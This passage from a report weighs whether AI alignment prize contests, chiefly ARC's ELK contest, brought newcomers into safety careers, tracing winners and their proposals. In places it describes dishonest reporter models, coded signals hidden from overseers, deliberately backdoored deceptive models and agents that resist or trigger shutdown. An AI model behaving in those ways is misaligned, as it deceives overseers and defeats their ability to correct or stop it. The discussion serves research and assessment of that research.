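At least one entrant took losing well and posted their proposal under ARC's announcement in case it gave someone else an idea. But entrants who gave up are less likely to post about it. A commenter on the earlier AI Alignment Prize suggested surveying applicants, which could show how common discouragement is.

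### Time taken from mentoring

The people who can judge alignment proposals are mostly the same people who could mentor a newcomer. Erich Grunewald, commenting on Wildeford's notes, guessed that each of 143 entries to another contest, Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prize, took about 27 hours to write and 1.4 hours to judge. This comes to about two years of full-time work, of which judging accounts for only around 200 hours.

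At the same rate, judging ELK's 197 proposals would have taken about 276 hours, or seven weeks of one person's time. The real total may well have been higher, since ARC also had to look for counterexamples and answer questions. That is a substantial amount of time for an organization with two researchers. A mentor could use the same hours to supervise five newcomers for about three months, at four hours a week each.

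A defender might say that those aren't simple alternatives, because someone has to choose the five people first and a contest is one way to do it. Judges also learn from the submissions. ARC reported that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it.

Without the contests, the judges might not have been mentoring. In the discussion of the fourth round, one researcher offered about four hours a week to new people but didn't know how to reach them. Someone else proposed paying a bonus to the mentors of successful newcomers. Others doubted that money would help much, because mentoring competes with research and grant evaluation, and most people able to mentor were already doing so. On this view, experts have a fixed amount of time and every contest uses some of it, so organizers should run one only if it finds people the experts then have time to teach.

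Delaney suggests that advanced AI could eventually help evaluate prizes, which would save expert time. This would be most useful where an entry has to meet a clear standard. But it might also mean that potential employers no longer read a stranger's work and like it, which is one way contests lead to jobs. Austin gave the example of an essay competition that Manifold, a prediction-market company, ran with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. He thought they had ended up hiring the winner as an editor.

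## Who won the ELK prizes and where they went

If contests find people whom ordinary hiring misses, the ELK winners should include outsiders who later took safety positions. If contests mostly reward people who were already joining the field, most winners should have been working on safety, or close to it, when they entered the contest. ARC published the winners' names, so readers can look some of them up.

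The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It also gave 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total paid to $274,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had been willing to pay for an especially promising idea.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 proposals from 25 people before January 14 and treated them as a first round. It paid $70,000 for proposals from seven of those people. (ARC gave the number as eight, perhaps counting Karnofsky, who was ineligible.) Half of the money went to entries involving two of the seven, Sam Marks, who was studying pure mathematics, and Jacob Hilton, who worked at the AI company OpenAI.

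At least eight of the 30 early proposals won, compared with at most 24 of the 167 later ones, so an early proposal was nearly twice as likely to win. Later entrants had more counterexamples to deal with, which may explain much of the gap. But early entrants also had very little time, since ARC published the report behind the contest on December 14, 2021, according to the list of posts on the *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page of GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror. Most people who could answer the report well within a month were probably already following alignment research.

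The final list contains 32 names, and the first-round announcement adds two more, Scott Viteri and Holly Mandel, for a total of 34. Excluding Karnofsky leaves 33 people who could accept a prize, including an entrant who asked to remain anonymous and whom the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called "P". There may have been a few more, because there were 32 prizes but the final list has only 27 entries apart from Karnofsky's. ARC described only the main families of proposals, and in the comments on the results it told one winner that it had been inconsistent about listing people more than once.

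In the table below, "not traced" means that public pages don't give a clear answer. "Not searched" means that the table uses no professional page for that person, so the label is not evidence that they left the field.

| Winner | January 2022 | Newcomer? | First safety position afterwards | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Marks | PhD student in mathematics, Harvard | Probably | MATS fellowship, summer 2022 | Leads a safety team at Anthropic |
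| Adam Jermyn | Astrophysics fellow, Flatiron Institute | Probably | Anthropic, after independent research | Anthropic, as of late 2025 |
| Nicholas Schiefer | Research assistant, MIT | Probably | Anthropic, May 2022 | Anthropic, from an undated profile |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Not traced | Not traced | MATS fellowship | Not traced |
| Oam Patel | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced; safety papers from 2023 | Not traced |
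| Jacob Hilton | Researcher, OpenAI | No | ARC, by June 2023 | Vice-president of research, ARC |
| Beth Barnes | Already in the field | No | ARC's evaluations project, by September 2022 | Not searched |
| Curtis Huebner | Not searched | Not searched | Alignment work with EleutherAI by May 2023, role unclear | Not searched |
| Victoria Krakovna, Abram Demski | Already in the field | No | Not applicable | Not searched |
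| Holden Karnofsky | On ARC's board | Ineligible | Not applicable | Not searched |
| "P" | Anonymous | Anonymous | Anonymous | Anonymous |
| Bryan Chen, Gary Dunkerley, Gabor Fuisz, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Ramana Kumar, James Lucassen, Holly Mandel, John Maxwell, Edmund Mills, James Payor, Mary Phuong, Andreas Robinson, Thane Ruthenis, Stefan Schouten, Maria Shakhova, Derek Shiller, Carl Shulman, Simon Skade, Nate Thomas, Vikrant Varma, Scott Viteri, Kevin Wang | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

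### From number theory to a safety team

Sam Marks is the best example for the contest's defenders. He writes on his academic home page, *Samuel Marks*, that he studied p-adic Hodge theory and prismatic cohomology at Harvard under Mark Kisin. Both are branches of pure mathematics with no obvious connection to AI. His $20,000 prize was the largest ARC awarded.

ARC listed him alone under one family of proposals, which required the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber covers the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond safe in its room. In a series of attempts, the robber puts the screen up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The camera catches the screen going up until the tenth attempt, when it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so an honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about both. But a reporter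 that predicts what a person watching would believe switches from "stolen" to "safe". The trainers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little.

It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. Comparing the predictor's internal states may not work, because the predictor might store its picture of the world as something like a set of sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence changes the state only slightly but greatly changes the facts it describes. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers sharply, so it would be penalized too. ARC knew of earlier work with a similar intuition, but no other winner is listed under that heading.

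Within a few months, Marks took a safety fellowship at MATS, a program that pairs people who want to do alignment research with experienced mentors. He was in its summer 2022 cohort, the first at full scale. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, the cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, from organizations including ARC and OpenAI. The fellows spent five weeks online and eight weeks in Berkeley.

He still finished his mathematics PhD, in May 2023, and then became a postdoctoral researcher under David Bau at Northeastern University. There he worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He now leads the Cognitive Oversight team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. MATS describes the team's work as related to honesty, alignment auditing and improving oversight, which is fairly close to the question he answered in 2022.

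### Two winners who went to Anthropic

In a joint entry, Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer proposed compressing the predictor's internal state before the reporter sees it. The compression would keep enough information to answer questions about the world, but discard the details that a dishonest reporter needs to predict what a human will believe. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that itself works out which possible worlds a human would think likely, then records only which of those worlds to describe. ARC wasn't sure that this was computationally feasible, and conceded that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder".

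Jermyn was an astrophysicist. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D* lists him as a fellow at the foundation's Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022, working on the evolution of stars, and then as an independent researcher on AI interpretability, safety and existential risk. By late 2025, the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* listed him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic.

Independent research counts as a safety position here only if somebody pays for it as a job or fellowship, and it isn't clear who paid for his. His first definite position is therefore the one at Anthropic. Given what he was doing just before, he probably works on safety there, but people at AI companies who don't work on safety also hold his title, "member of technical staff."

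Schiefer moved faster. According to his profile on The Org, a site that collects company staff lists, he worked on iCloud at Apple until August 2020, then as a research assistant at MIT until August 2022. It lists him as starting at Anthropic in May 2022, about two months after ARC announced the results. Such profiles are weak evidence, and the MIT and Anthropic dates overlap by three months. However, his page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, also gives Anthropic as his organization. It lists six papers, including *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on whether safety training removes deceptive behavior deliberately put into a model. This makes it fairly likely that he had a safety position for at least part of his time there.

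Jermyn and Schiefer were both new to AI safety, as far as their profiles show, but neither looks like someone a technical employer would have overlooked. Jermyn had a Cambridge doctorate and several well-known scholarships, and Schiefer had been an engineer at a large technology company. Even if a contest didn't uncover hidden talent here, it might have been useful in getting such people to consider the field at all.

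### Two winners whose starting point is unclear

ARC published the results on March 9, 2022, and encouraged entrants to post their own proposals. Hoagy Cunningham, who writes on LessWrong as Hoagy, posted his that day. It belonged to the largest family of proposals, which rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI. At the end of April he posted a follow-up, *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, on that family's main weakness. He seems to have kept working on the problem after the prize money stopped.

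In July he posted an attempt to rebuild EfficientZero, a system that learns to play video games, and in October he posted a research agenda with a co-author. A MATS fellowship led to the work he is best known for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, addresses the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. This may be because the model represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. The researchers trained a second, smaller network to separate those features. MATS counts 1,062 citations of the paper, which makes it one of the more influential works by an ELK winner.

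If Cunningham was a newcomer in January 2022, his path is as good an example as Marks's. But his occupation at the time and his employer in 2026 have not been traced.

ML Anthology's *Patel, Oam* page lists three papers from 2023 to 2025, all of which bear on safety. The first, written with Kenneth Li and others, is about eliciting truthful answers from a language model. Its aim is nearly the same as ELK's, but its method is experimental and works on real models. Patel clearly went on contributing to the field, but the papers alone don't show that Patel had a position in it, since many people publish on safety as students or alongside another job.

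His ELK proposal was to train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough that honesty would be the easiest policy for its reporter, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment to stay honest. ARC replied that a predictor might acquire a second, completely different way of modelling the world, and that translating this new part honestly could take more work than adding a dishonest reporter for it.

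All of these five winners except Schiefer went on to study what happens inside neural networks. ELK may have suited people with that interest, because an honest reporter has to read the predictor's internal state. But entrants reasoned about imaginary systems and ran no experiments, while these winners later spent much of their time training and testing real systems. Their success is some evidence that a good ELK proposal indicates general ability, but weaker evidence that the contest measured the particular skills their later jobs required.

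### Winners who already worked in the field

Like Marks, Jacob Hilton trained in pure mathematics. He has a PhD in set theory from the University of Leeds, but by the time of the contest he had moved to OpenAI. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* lists his subjects there as scaling laws, interpretability and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. On January 17, 2022, three days after the first round closed, Hilton posted an essay on truthful language models as preparation for aligning more advanced AI. He had also posted on LessWrong as early as 2017.

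Victoria Krakovna, Abram Demski and Beth Barnes were also already in the field. Krakovna entered with Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, and their proposal was in the same family as Cunningham's. Barnes and Nate Thomas proposed a series of reporters, as did Patel and Derek Shiller.

Demski, like Marks, was the only winner under his heading. He suggested using the reporter to make the smallest change to the predictor's state that would reverse one of the reporter's answers. The predictor would then rerun its calculations, and a person would judge whether the reporter's other answers still made sense together. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that checks one fixed part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it finds any, it treats them as a coded instruction about which imaginary situation to describe, and answers consistently about that situation.

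So the winners' experience didn't neatly predict whether their ideas were original. Two of the families had only one winner each, an established researcher in one and a student of number theory in the other. In the series-of-reporters family, an established researcher arrived at the same approach as entrants who may have had much less experience.

Curtis Huebner is harder to classify. In May 2023 he posted *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI*, a summary of alignment work at a research group best known for open language models. He was evidently involved in that work by then, but the post's date doesn't show what he was doing before the contest.

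### How many were newcomers

Of the 33 winners who could accept a prize, at least six later held positions that were probably in safety: Marks, Jermyn, Schiefer, Cunningham, Hilton and Barnes. Three of them (Marks, Jermyn and Schiefer) were probably newcomers. If we count every unknown case as a failure, 3 of the 33 winners, or 9%, were newcomers who went on to a safety position. If we don't count a general technical job at Anthropic as a safety position, only Marks remains.

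The proportion is very different if we leave out the unknown cases. Of the seven winners whose starting point is reasonably clear, three were newcomers and four, counting Krakovna and Demski, were not. All three newcomers later took what was probably a safety position.

Neither proportion is a good estimate. The 9% figure is correct only if the two dozen people whose careers are missing from the table did nothing in safety. The other figure depends on who is easy to find. A winner who now leads a team at Anthropic has a profile on several websites, while somebody who won $5,000 and went back to software engineering usually has no page that mentions the prize. We therefore expect the first few winners anyone looks up to be the ones who stayed in safety.

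We can say only that between 3 and 29 of the 33 winners were newcomers who later took safety positions. The upper figure excludes only the four winners who were clearly in the field already. The true maximum must be much lower, since some of the others, such as the people who entered jointly with Krakovna and Barnes, were probably in the field too. Researching the remaining names for a few days would narrow the range considerably, though some winners would be hard to identify. Kevin Wang, for example, is a common name, so finding a safety researcher called Kevin Wang wouldn't show that he was the winner.

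Even a complete table of winners would cover only a minority of entrants. If later entrants submitted as many proposals each as those in the first round, about 160 people took part and roughly a fifth of them won. ARC didn't name entrants who won nothing or received only an honorable mention.

Looking only at winners could bias the picture in either direction. Winners were presumably abler or better prepared than other entrants, so their careers would probably have gone better even if ARC had given out no prizes. But someone who spent a week on a losing proposal may have learned enough to apply for a fellowship that summer. That would be a success for the contest, but it wouldn't show up in a search of the winners.

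### Whom ARC hired

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) advertised for one or two new researchers on the day the ELK report came out. In a parallel notice, it offered internships of one to three months, mainly for summer 2022. These were open to students and anyone considering a career change, and the pay offered was $15,000 a month, about twice the average ELK prize. ARC later marked both notices closed but did not add the names of anyone it had taken on.

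The first clear evidence of the outcome is ARC's June 2023 description of its theory team as Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton, plus up to three temporary members. Hilton was the team's only new permanent member after a year and a half. He had won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another. This report does not establish whether he joined through the 2022 hiring round.

Hilton has since served as ARC's executive director. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* now lists him as vice-president of research, with Christiano as executive director. If one good hire was enough to justify the contest, as Karnofsky's account of its purpose suggests, Hilton is an obvious candidate for that hire.

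ARC probably didn't need a contest to find Hilton. Christiano used to run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, and Hilton worked there on closely related subjects, so they very likely knew each other's work before ARC offered any prizes. ARC may have learned from Hilton's proposals that he was good at its kind of theory, or he may have learned that he enjoyed it. Either would be useful, but very different from finding a stranger who had ruled himself out.

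Beth Barnes is the other winner who worked at ARC. By September 2022 she was advertising jobs on its evaluations project, and in 2023 she wrote about the project's tests of GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous capabilities. The project later became a separate organization, METR, according to Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)*. It isn't clear when Barnes started at ARC, so she may have been there, or about to join, when she entered the contest. Either way, evaluating existing models is different from the work that the ELK contest resembled.

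The internships may have contributed more to the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) than the prizes did. A 2025 progress report on ARC's blog mentions that its writer "first interned in 2022". This is apparently Eric Neyman, who posted an ARC progress update that November and had proved a result for ARC in 2023. Neyman isn't among the named ELK winners. He could have entered and lost, or won only an honorable mention, but nothing in the public record connects him with the contest.

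In September 2026 the Alignment Research Center listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Hilton is the only one of the five who is a named ELK winner. Lecomte has a Stanford PhD and worked on computational complexity before he moved into AI safety. Winer comes from statistical physics. Wu had already worked on other mathematical approaches to interpretability.

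ARC didn't credit the contest with any hire in its hiring notices or its announcement of the results. This is weak evidence that the contest produced none, because organizations rarely explain in a job advertisement how they found their existing staff. But if the contest had worked well for recruitment, ARC would have had a good reason to mention it, since it was again asking strangers to apply and still telling them they needed no research record.

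ARC's later recruiting methods also differ from the contest. In 2023, applicants took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, followed by a phone call and a day on site. ARC invited people without an obvious research record to visit as researchers for one to three months. It expected about half of them to stay, but by 2025 it had lowered that estimate to between a third and a half. ARC also takes part in MATS, as it did in 2022, and now requires, among other things, that the fellows it supervises might be interested in joining full-time by September 2027. A visit or fellowship lets ARC watch someone work for much longer than it takes to write an ELK proposal.

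### The matrix completion prizes

ARC held a second contest in May 2023, on purely mathematical questions. It offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems about positive semidefinite matrices (Christiano, *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, 2023). A symmetric matrix M (a square table of numbers that reads the same across as down) is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv is at least zero for every vector v.

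The first problem starts with an n × n matrix in which only m of the entries are known, including all those on the diagonal. The task is to decide, in a number of steps roughly proportional to n times m, whether the missing entries can be filled in to make the matrix positive semidefinite. Small cases are easy. For example, if a 3 × 3 matrix has 1s on the diagonal, and the entries linking the first row to the second and the second to the third are also 1, then the missing entry has to be 1. The difficulty is doing this quickly for very large matrices.

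In the second problem, the entrant is given a matrix A and must find a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in m chosen entries. AAᵀ itself would work, but calculating all of it can take too long. ARC wanted answers because it was looking for fast ways to estimate quantities such as the variance of a neural network's output.

Unlike ELK, this contest required no knowledge of alignment. One reader was delighted to see a precise open problem and hoped that more of them would "engage the broader math/CS community". ARC offered co-authorship if a solution became a significant part of a paper, which would have given a newcomer a publication and a connection to its researchers. As with ELK, ARC also pointed job applicants to the problems. In a June 2023 job notice, while the contest was open, it suggested them as one way for readers to find out whether they might be able to contribute.

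*Matrix completion prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that nobody solved either problem. ARC awarded three partial prizes of $500. One went to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a paper, one to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the question to another known quantity, and one to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for a comment on the announcement. ARC mainly learned that the problems were hard and that it probably wasn't missing a simple solution.

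None of the four is on the current staff of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but Stavrianos did work with it later. ARC has since named him in a group of its researchers, visitors and collaborators who contributed to one of its posts, without specifying which he was. He and Bagchi had argued that the first problem was probably about as hard as finding an extreme eigenvalue of a large matrix of mostly zeros, where the usual fast methods slow down badly if the answer has to be very precise. ARC ended up with a similar view.

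*Jacob Stavrianos*, a CV that probably belongs to the same Stavrianos, describes a Stanford mathematics student who spent the summers of 2021 and 2022 at trading firms. A recruiter would hope for a mathematical contest to bring students like him into alignment theory. But Stavrianos and Bagchi mentioned in their comment that they had already discussed a similar objection with Christiano. They may have met him because of the prize, or heard about it because they already knew him.

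In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced another contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, in which entrants write an algorithm to estimate the average output of a randomly generated neural network from its internal weights. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the contest is meant to produce better algorithms and to show how much language models can contribute. It does not give recruitment as a reason. A footnote describes ARC's earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda", and ELK was presumably one of the pedagogical ones.

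The new rules would also make the contest harder to use for hiring. Entrants may use language models as much as they like, and don't have to understand the code that the models write. From a high score, ARC will learn that an algorithm works, but not necessarily that the entrant could have designed it. ARC is offering a separate prize for the best idea explained in a technical report. It expects that understanding the code will help there, and an employer would learn more about an entrant from the report.

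## What happened to the winners of other alignment contests

Most ELK winners' careers are unknown, even though ELK is the best-documented alignment contest. For the other contests, the organizers' announcements name the winners and sometimes give their employers at the time. These details help in working out how many winners were newcomers, but much less in finding out where they work in 2026.

In the table below, "not checked" means that none of the table's sources cover the matter, and "no hire found" means only that a brief web search found none.

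| Contest | Was recruiting a stated purpose? | Winners | Newcomers among them | Later positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–18 | No | 14 people | Probably one; at most six | One internship; the rest not checked |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Not checked | 11 entries | Not checked | Not checked |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | Yes | 10 people | At most six | Not checked |
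| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | No | 8 people | Not checked | Not checked |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge, 2023 | Yes | 10 entries | Not checked | No hire found |
| Dwarkesh Patel's blog prize, 2026 | Yes | 3 essays | Not checked | No hire found |
| ChinaTalk's contest, 2026 | Yes | None found | Not applicable | Too early to tell |

The table omits a 2022 contest for students because its winners and their careers have not been checked. Entrants wrote distillations, which are clear explanations of existing research. This is easier for a beginner than proposing something new, so the contest may have attracted more newcomers than the others.

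### The fourteen winners of the AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize asked for "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas for AI alignment", which entrants had to post publicly. Paul Christiano funded it about four years before ARC ran the ELK contest. The organizers did not mention any job openings. In *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next*, they told entrants that their participation was "the whole point", since people could only make progress on alignment by working on it.

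| Round | Time allowed | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | People winning for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November–December 2017 | about 40 | 6 | $15,000 | 6 |
| 2 | January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | 4 |
| 3 | April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | 1 |
| 4 | July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | 3 |

The four rounds awarded 6, 5, 2 and 4 prizes, which Sempere gives as the numbers of people rewarded. Pairs of authors shared one prize in the second round and one in the fourth, but Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy each won three times and Alexander Turner won twice, so the 17 prizes went to 14 people.

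The organizers listed an institution for seven of the 14 winners. Garrabrant and Kosoy were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Tobias Baumann and Caspar Oesterheld at the Foundational Research Institute, and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter were at the Australian National University, and Everitt was also at the AI company DeepMind. These seven already had time and colleagues for research. An eighth winner, Abram Demski, shared his prize with Garrabrant for a series of posts they wrote together.

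Three winners, John Maxwell and Alex Mennen in the first round and Alex Zhu in the second, had no affiliation. They seem the most likely to be newcomers, though people can be experienced in a field without having an employer in it. In the comments on the first results, someone who appears to be Mennen said he had one of his winning ideas during AI Summer Fellows 2017, a short program for people interested in alignment research. If that program counts as a safety fellowship, he wasn't a newcomer.

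Mowshowitz and colleagues rewarded Maxwell's entry for its philosophical ideas, which they wrote were intriguing, even though they weren't fans of his overall proposal. A John Maxwell is also among the ELK winners. If he is the same person, he was still entering alignment contests four years later, though this doesn't show whether he ever worked in the field.

Turner is the clearest case of a newcomer. He was a PhD student in another area, and in a comment on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* he wrote that during the third round he had been finishing coursework and researching the computational design of molecules. He was replying to someone who had concluded from the list of winners that all of them either worked full-time on alignment or had enough financial support to concentrate on it.

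Turner's first winning entry was about whitelisting, a way of letting an AI make only approved kinds of changes to its surroundings. A robot crossing a room could move a chair, for example, but not break a vase. However, the AI may also try to stop others from making unapproved changes. Demski had pointed out this "clinginess", and Turner expected to spend a whole summer fixing it. He found an answer during a flight, after about five hours of work, then spent three hours formalizing it and five making it presentable. The total of about 13 hours is less than half the 30 that an ARC researcher later proposed as a good result for a newcomer to ELK, although Turner had already been thinking about the subject for months.

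Whitelisting was part of his application to CHAI, so he presumably had the idea before interning there and probably entered the contest as a newcomer. He had finished the internship by his second win, in January 2019, but he still had no research funding during the school year and spent some of his time as a teaching assistant.

Turner is the only probable newcomer among the 14, though Maxwell and Zhu may also have been new. A generous upper limit is six, which also counts Mennen, as well as Ryan Carey and Wei Dai, whose affiliations the organizers didn't give.

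### Why people stopped entering

The largest fall came between the second and third rounds, when the number of entries dropped by two-thirds. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) first thought that two and a half months might be too short, so the organizers gave entrants five and a half months for the fourth round. They also raised the top prize from $5,000 to $7,500. They received ten entries, so modest increases in time and money don't seem to have been enough to reverse the fall.

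About 15% of entries won a prize in the first round, compared with 40% in the fourth and last, and the average payout per entry rose from under $400 to $2,000. One commenter expected these better odds to attract people and stop the decline in entries. The organizer who had suggested ending the prize thought that prestige would have the opposite effect, because a contest with few entries is less impressive to win and so attracts even fewer the next time.

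That organizer said it wasn't fun to work on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause. He had no good ideas for making it grow, and thought that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. He still considered the prize a good use of money, and said its main drawback was the time it took. A commenter replied that the last two rounds looked like a reasonable steady level for a prize of this size, and that the first two had raised expectations too high.

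The dispute is difficult to settle with four rounds, but for recruitment, who stopped entering matters more than how many did. Turner suspected that the first round had drawn about 30 people who wouldn't otherwise have tried alignment research. This estimate is very rough because he only subtracted the number of entries in the fourth round from the number in the first. If he was right, the prize lost most of its newcomers and kept the professionals. The list of winners is consistent with this, but it would look much the same if the newcomers had kept entering and losing.

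One commenter wondered whether competing with researchers who already had funding had put people off, and proposed splitting the prize in two. One part would be a prestigious award for the best work. The other would run continuously and pay for any entry above a certain standard, minus any salary or grants the author had already received for it. This would have shifted money from people like Garrabrant to people like Turner.

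One of the organizers promised to write up his lessons from the prize within a month. Readers reminded him, but a later commenter looked for the post and couldn't find it.

### AI Alignment Awards

The organizers of AI Alignment Awards were much more explicit about wanting newcomers. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* lists finding promising researchers first among their hopes for the contest. They expected people who could reason well about goal misgeneralization or the shutdown problem to be well suited to alignment research, and thought working on these problems would help entrants "think like an alignment researcher".

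The organizers had also planned to judge more than whether an idea worked. An early version of the rules gave half the marks for explaining how the proposal addressed a core problem, a quarter for understanding the problem, and a quarter for describing the proposal's limitations. They later replaced these rules, so the weights may have changed. Still, a recruiter would want to know how a candidate did on all three.

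Junior researchers screened the 118 submissions, and three senior researchers, Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth, judged those that passed. In July 2023, the organizers announced seven winning entries by ten people. The prizes ranged from $5,000 to $16,000, below the advertised maximum of $100,000.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for his work on the shutdown problem. He proved two theorems that together suggest, roughly, that the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button or to make them press it. The theorems depend on several assumptions about the agent's preferences, so he looked for one that a designer could safely drop.

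Thornley chose completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or values them exactly equally, in which case adding a small bonus to one makes the agent prefer it. People often lack complete preferences. Someone torn between two careers may stay torn even if one salary rises by $10. Thornley proposed building agents with similarly incomplete preferences between any two courses of events in which the shutdown button is pressed at different times. Such an agent would have no reason to give up anything, however small, to delay or hasten its shutdown. To train it, designers would put it in the same situation many times and reward it for choosing each option equally often.

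Soares praised the entry for breaking the problem into finer assumptions, but wished it were shorter. Thornley wrote that he intended to keep investigating the idea. I have not checked where he was working at the time or where he works in 2026.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a smaller result, which shows how little equipment a good entry can require. He took two conditions that seem desirable in an agent that doesn't care whether it is shut down:

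- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- If one action is better than another when shutdown happens, and also better when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, whatever the two chances of shutdown are.

Snyder proved that any agent that satisfies both conditions in every situation must have circular preferences. His proof uses a choice among four actions, and the invented numbers below illustrate such a choice.

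| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| D | 90% | 9 | 4 | 8.5 |

A is better than B in both outcomes, so the second condition requires the agent to prefer A. The first condition requires it to prefer B to C, since the chance of shutdown is equal and B has the higher expected utility. The agent must also prefer C to D by the second condition and D to A by the first, so its preferences are circular. Soares expected the result to be a useful tool for analyzing other people's proposals. An employer can check an argument like this without knowing the author's degree or previous jobs, which is what defenders of contests hope for.

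Other winning entries were much larger. Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of other language models. They produced 154 datasets and had paid raters check the examples. They found, among other things, that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinion back to them. This was a full experimental project, and people who could run it were almost certainly working in the field or very close to it. (The organizers paid only the other three because Perez had been an adviser.)

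The short format may therefore have misled newcomers about how much work other entrants had put in. The organizers asked for 500 words but accepted supplementary material, and at least three other winners referred readers to an attached document. One of these documents was a research paper with its own appendix.

Thane Ruthenis, who won $11,000 for a mathematical framework on goal misgeneralization, shares a name with an ELK winner and is very probably the same person. If so, AI Alignment Awards didn't discover him, although he may still count as a newcomer in the strict sense. At most six of the ten winners were newcomers if we exclude only Perez's team. Paul de Font-Reaulx may well have been one. He wrote that his ideas needed more integration with the existing alignment literature, which he hoped to provide later.

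The judges' comments may have been as useful to these people as the money. In *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, Wentworth wrote that Ruthenis's proposal wasn't particularly promising but showed "an unusually strong grasp" of one part of the problem. He called de Font-Reaulx's central idea interesting and new to him, but noted that it had little technical development. A public comment like this from a known researcher is close to a reference, and an employer can learn more from it than from the size of the prize.

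But a good reference only helps if somebody is hiring for that kind of work. A researcher who had worked a lot on corrigibility, the broader problem of building AI that accepts correction, welcomed the contest because almost nobody else was working on the subject. The organizers knew of only a handful of serious attempts at the two problems. Choosing neglected questions made it easier for newcomers to contribute, but it probably also meant that few employers were hiring for the specific work the winners had shown they could do.

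It's also unclear how many people saw the announcement. One reader congratulated the winners but mentioned never having heard of the competition. An entrant who didn't say they had won anything thought entering was worthwhile because it forced them to read more about how complex alignment is.

### Contests with other purposes

Sam Bowman argued that the Inverse Scaling Prize had clearer criteria than AI Alignment Awards, a larger and more varied panel, and additional outside reviewers. Winning it might therefore carry more weight with a university machine-learning group. Entrants looked for tasks at which larger models do worse, which was also closer to the experiments that several ELK winners later did in their jobs. The contest would be a good place to look for newcomers who found positions, but its winners' careers haven't been checked.

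Schukraft describes the goal of Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest as finding considerations that could change the organization's views about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it could be. Recruiting researchers wasn't part of that goal. The six winning entries, by eight people, received between $25,000 and $50,000 each, and most of these prizes were larger than any that ARC or AI Alignment Awards gave.

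Quintin Pope won one of the two first prizes. He argued against using human evolution as evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behavior does not. David Wheaton won a second prize of $37,500 for arguing that deceptive alignment, where an AI behaves well in training only so it can pursue other goals later, is less than 1% likely by default. The announcement doesn't give either man's occupation, and their later careers have not been checked.

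Most of the other winning titles also question some reason for alarm. This is natural, since the contest asked people to challenge a funder's assumptions, but it makes the results hard to judge as recruitment. Someone who has just argued that a danger is very unlikely may have less reason to go into safety research, even if they would be excellent at it.

The contest could also reward essays written before it launched. Open Philanthropy launched it in March 2023, but it accepted work first published from September 23, 2022, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Some authors may have written with the prize in mind, since the contest had been announced in advance in 2022, but others could have submitted an essay that was already online.

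### Contests that doubled as hiring rounds

OpenAI came closest to using a contest to hire for an AI safety team. In 2023 it set up a Preparedness team to track and guard against catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as the models helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced the team along with a challenge, which was partly meant to recruit for it. Entrants had to think of ways people might misuse such a model, and OpenAI said it would look for candidates among the top contenders.

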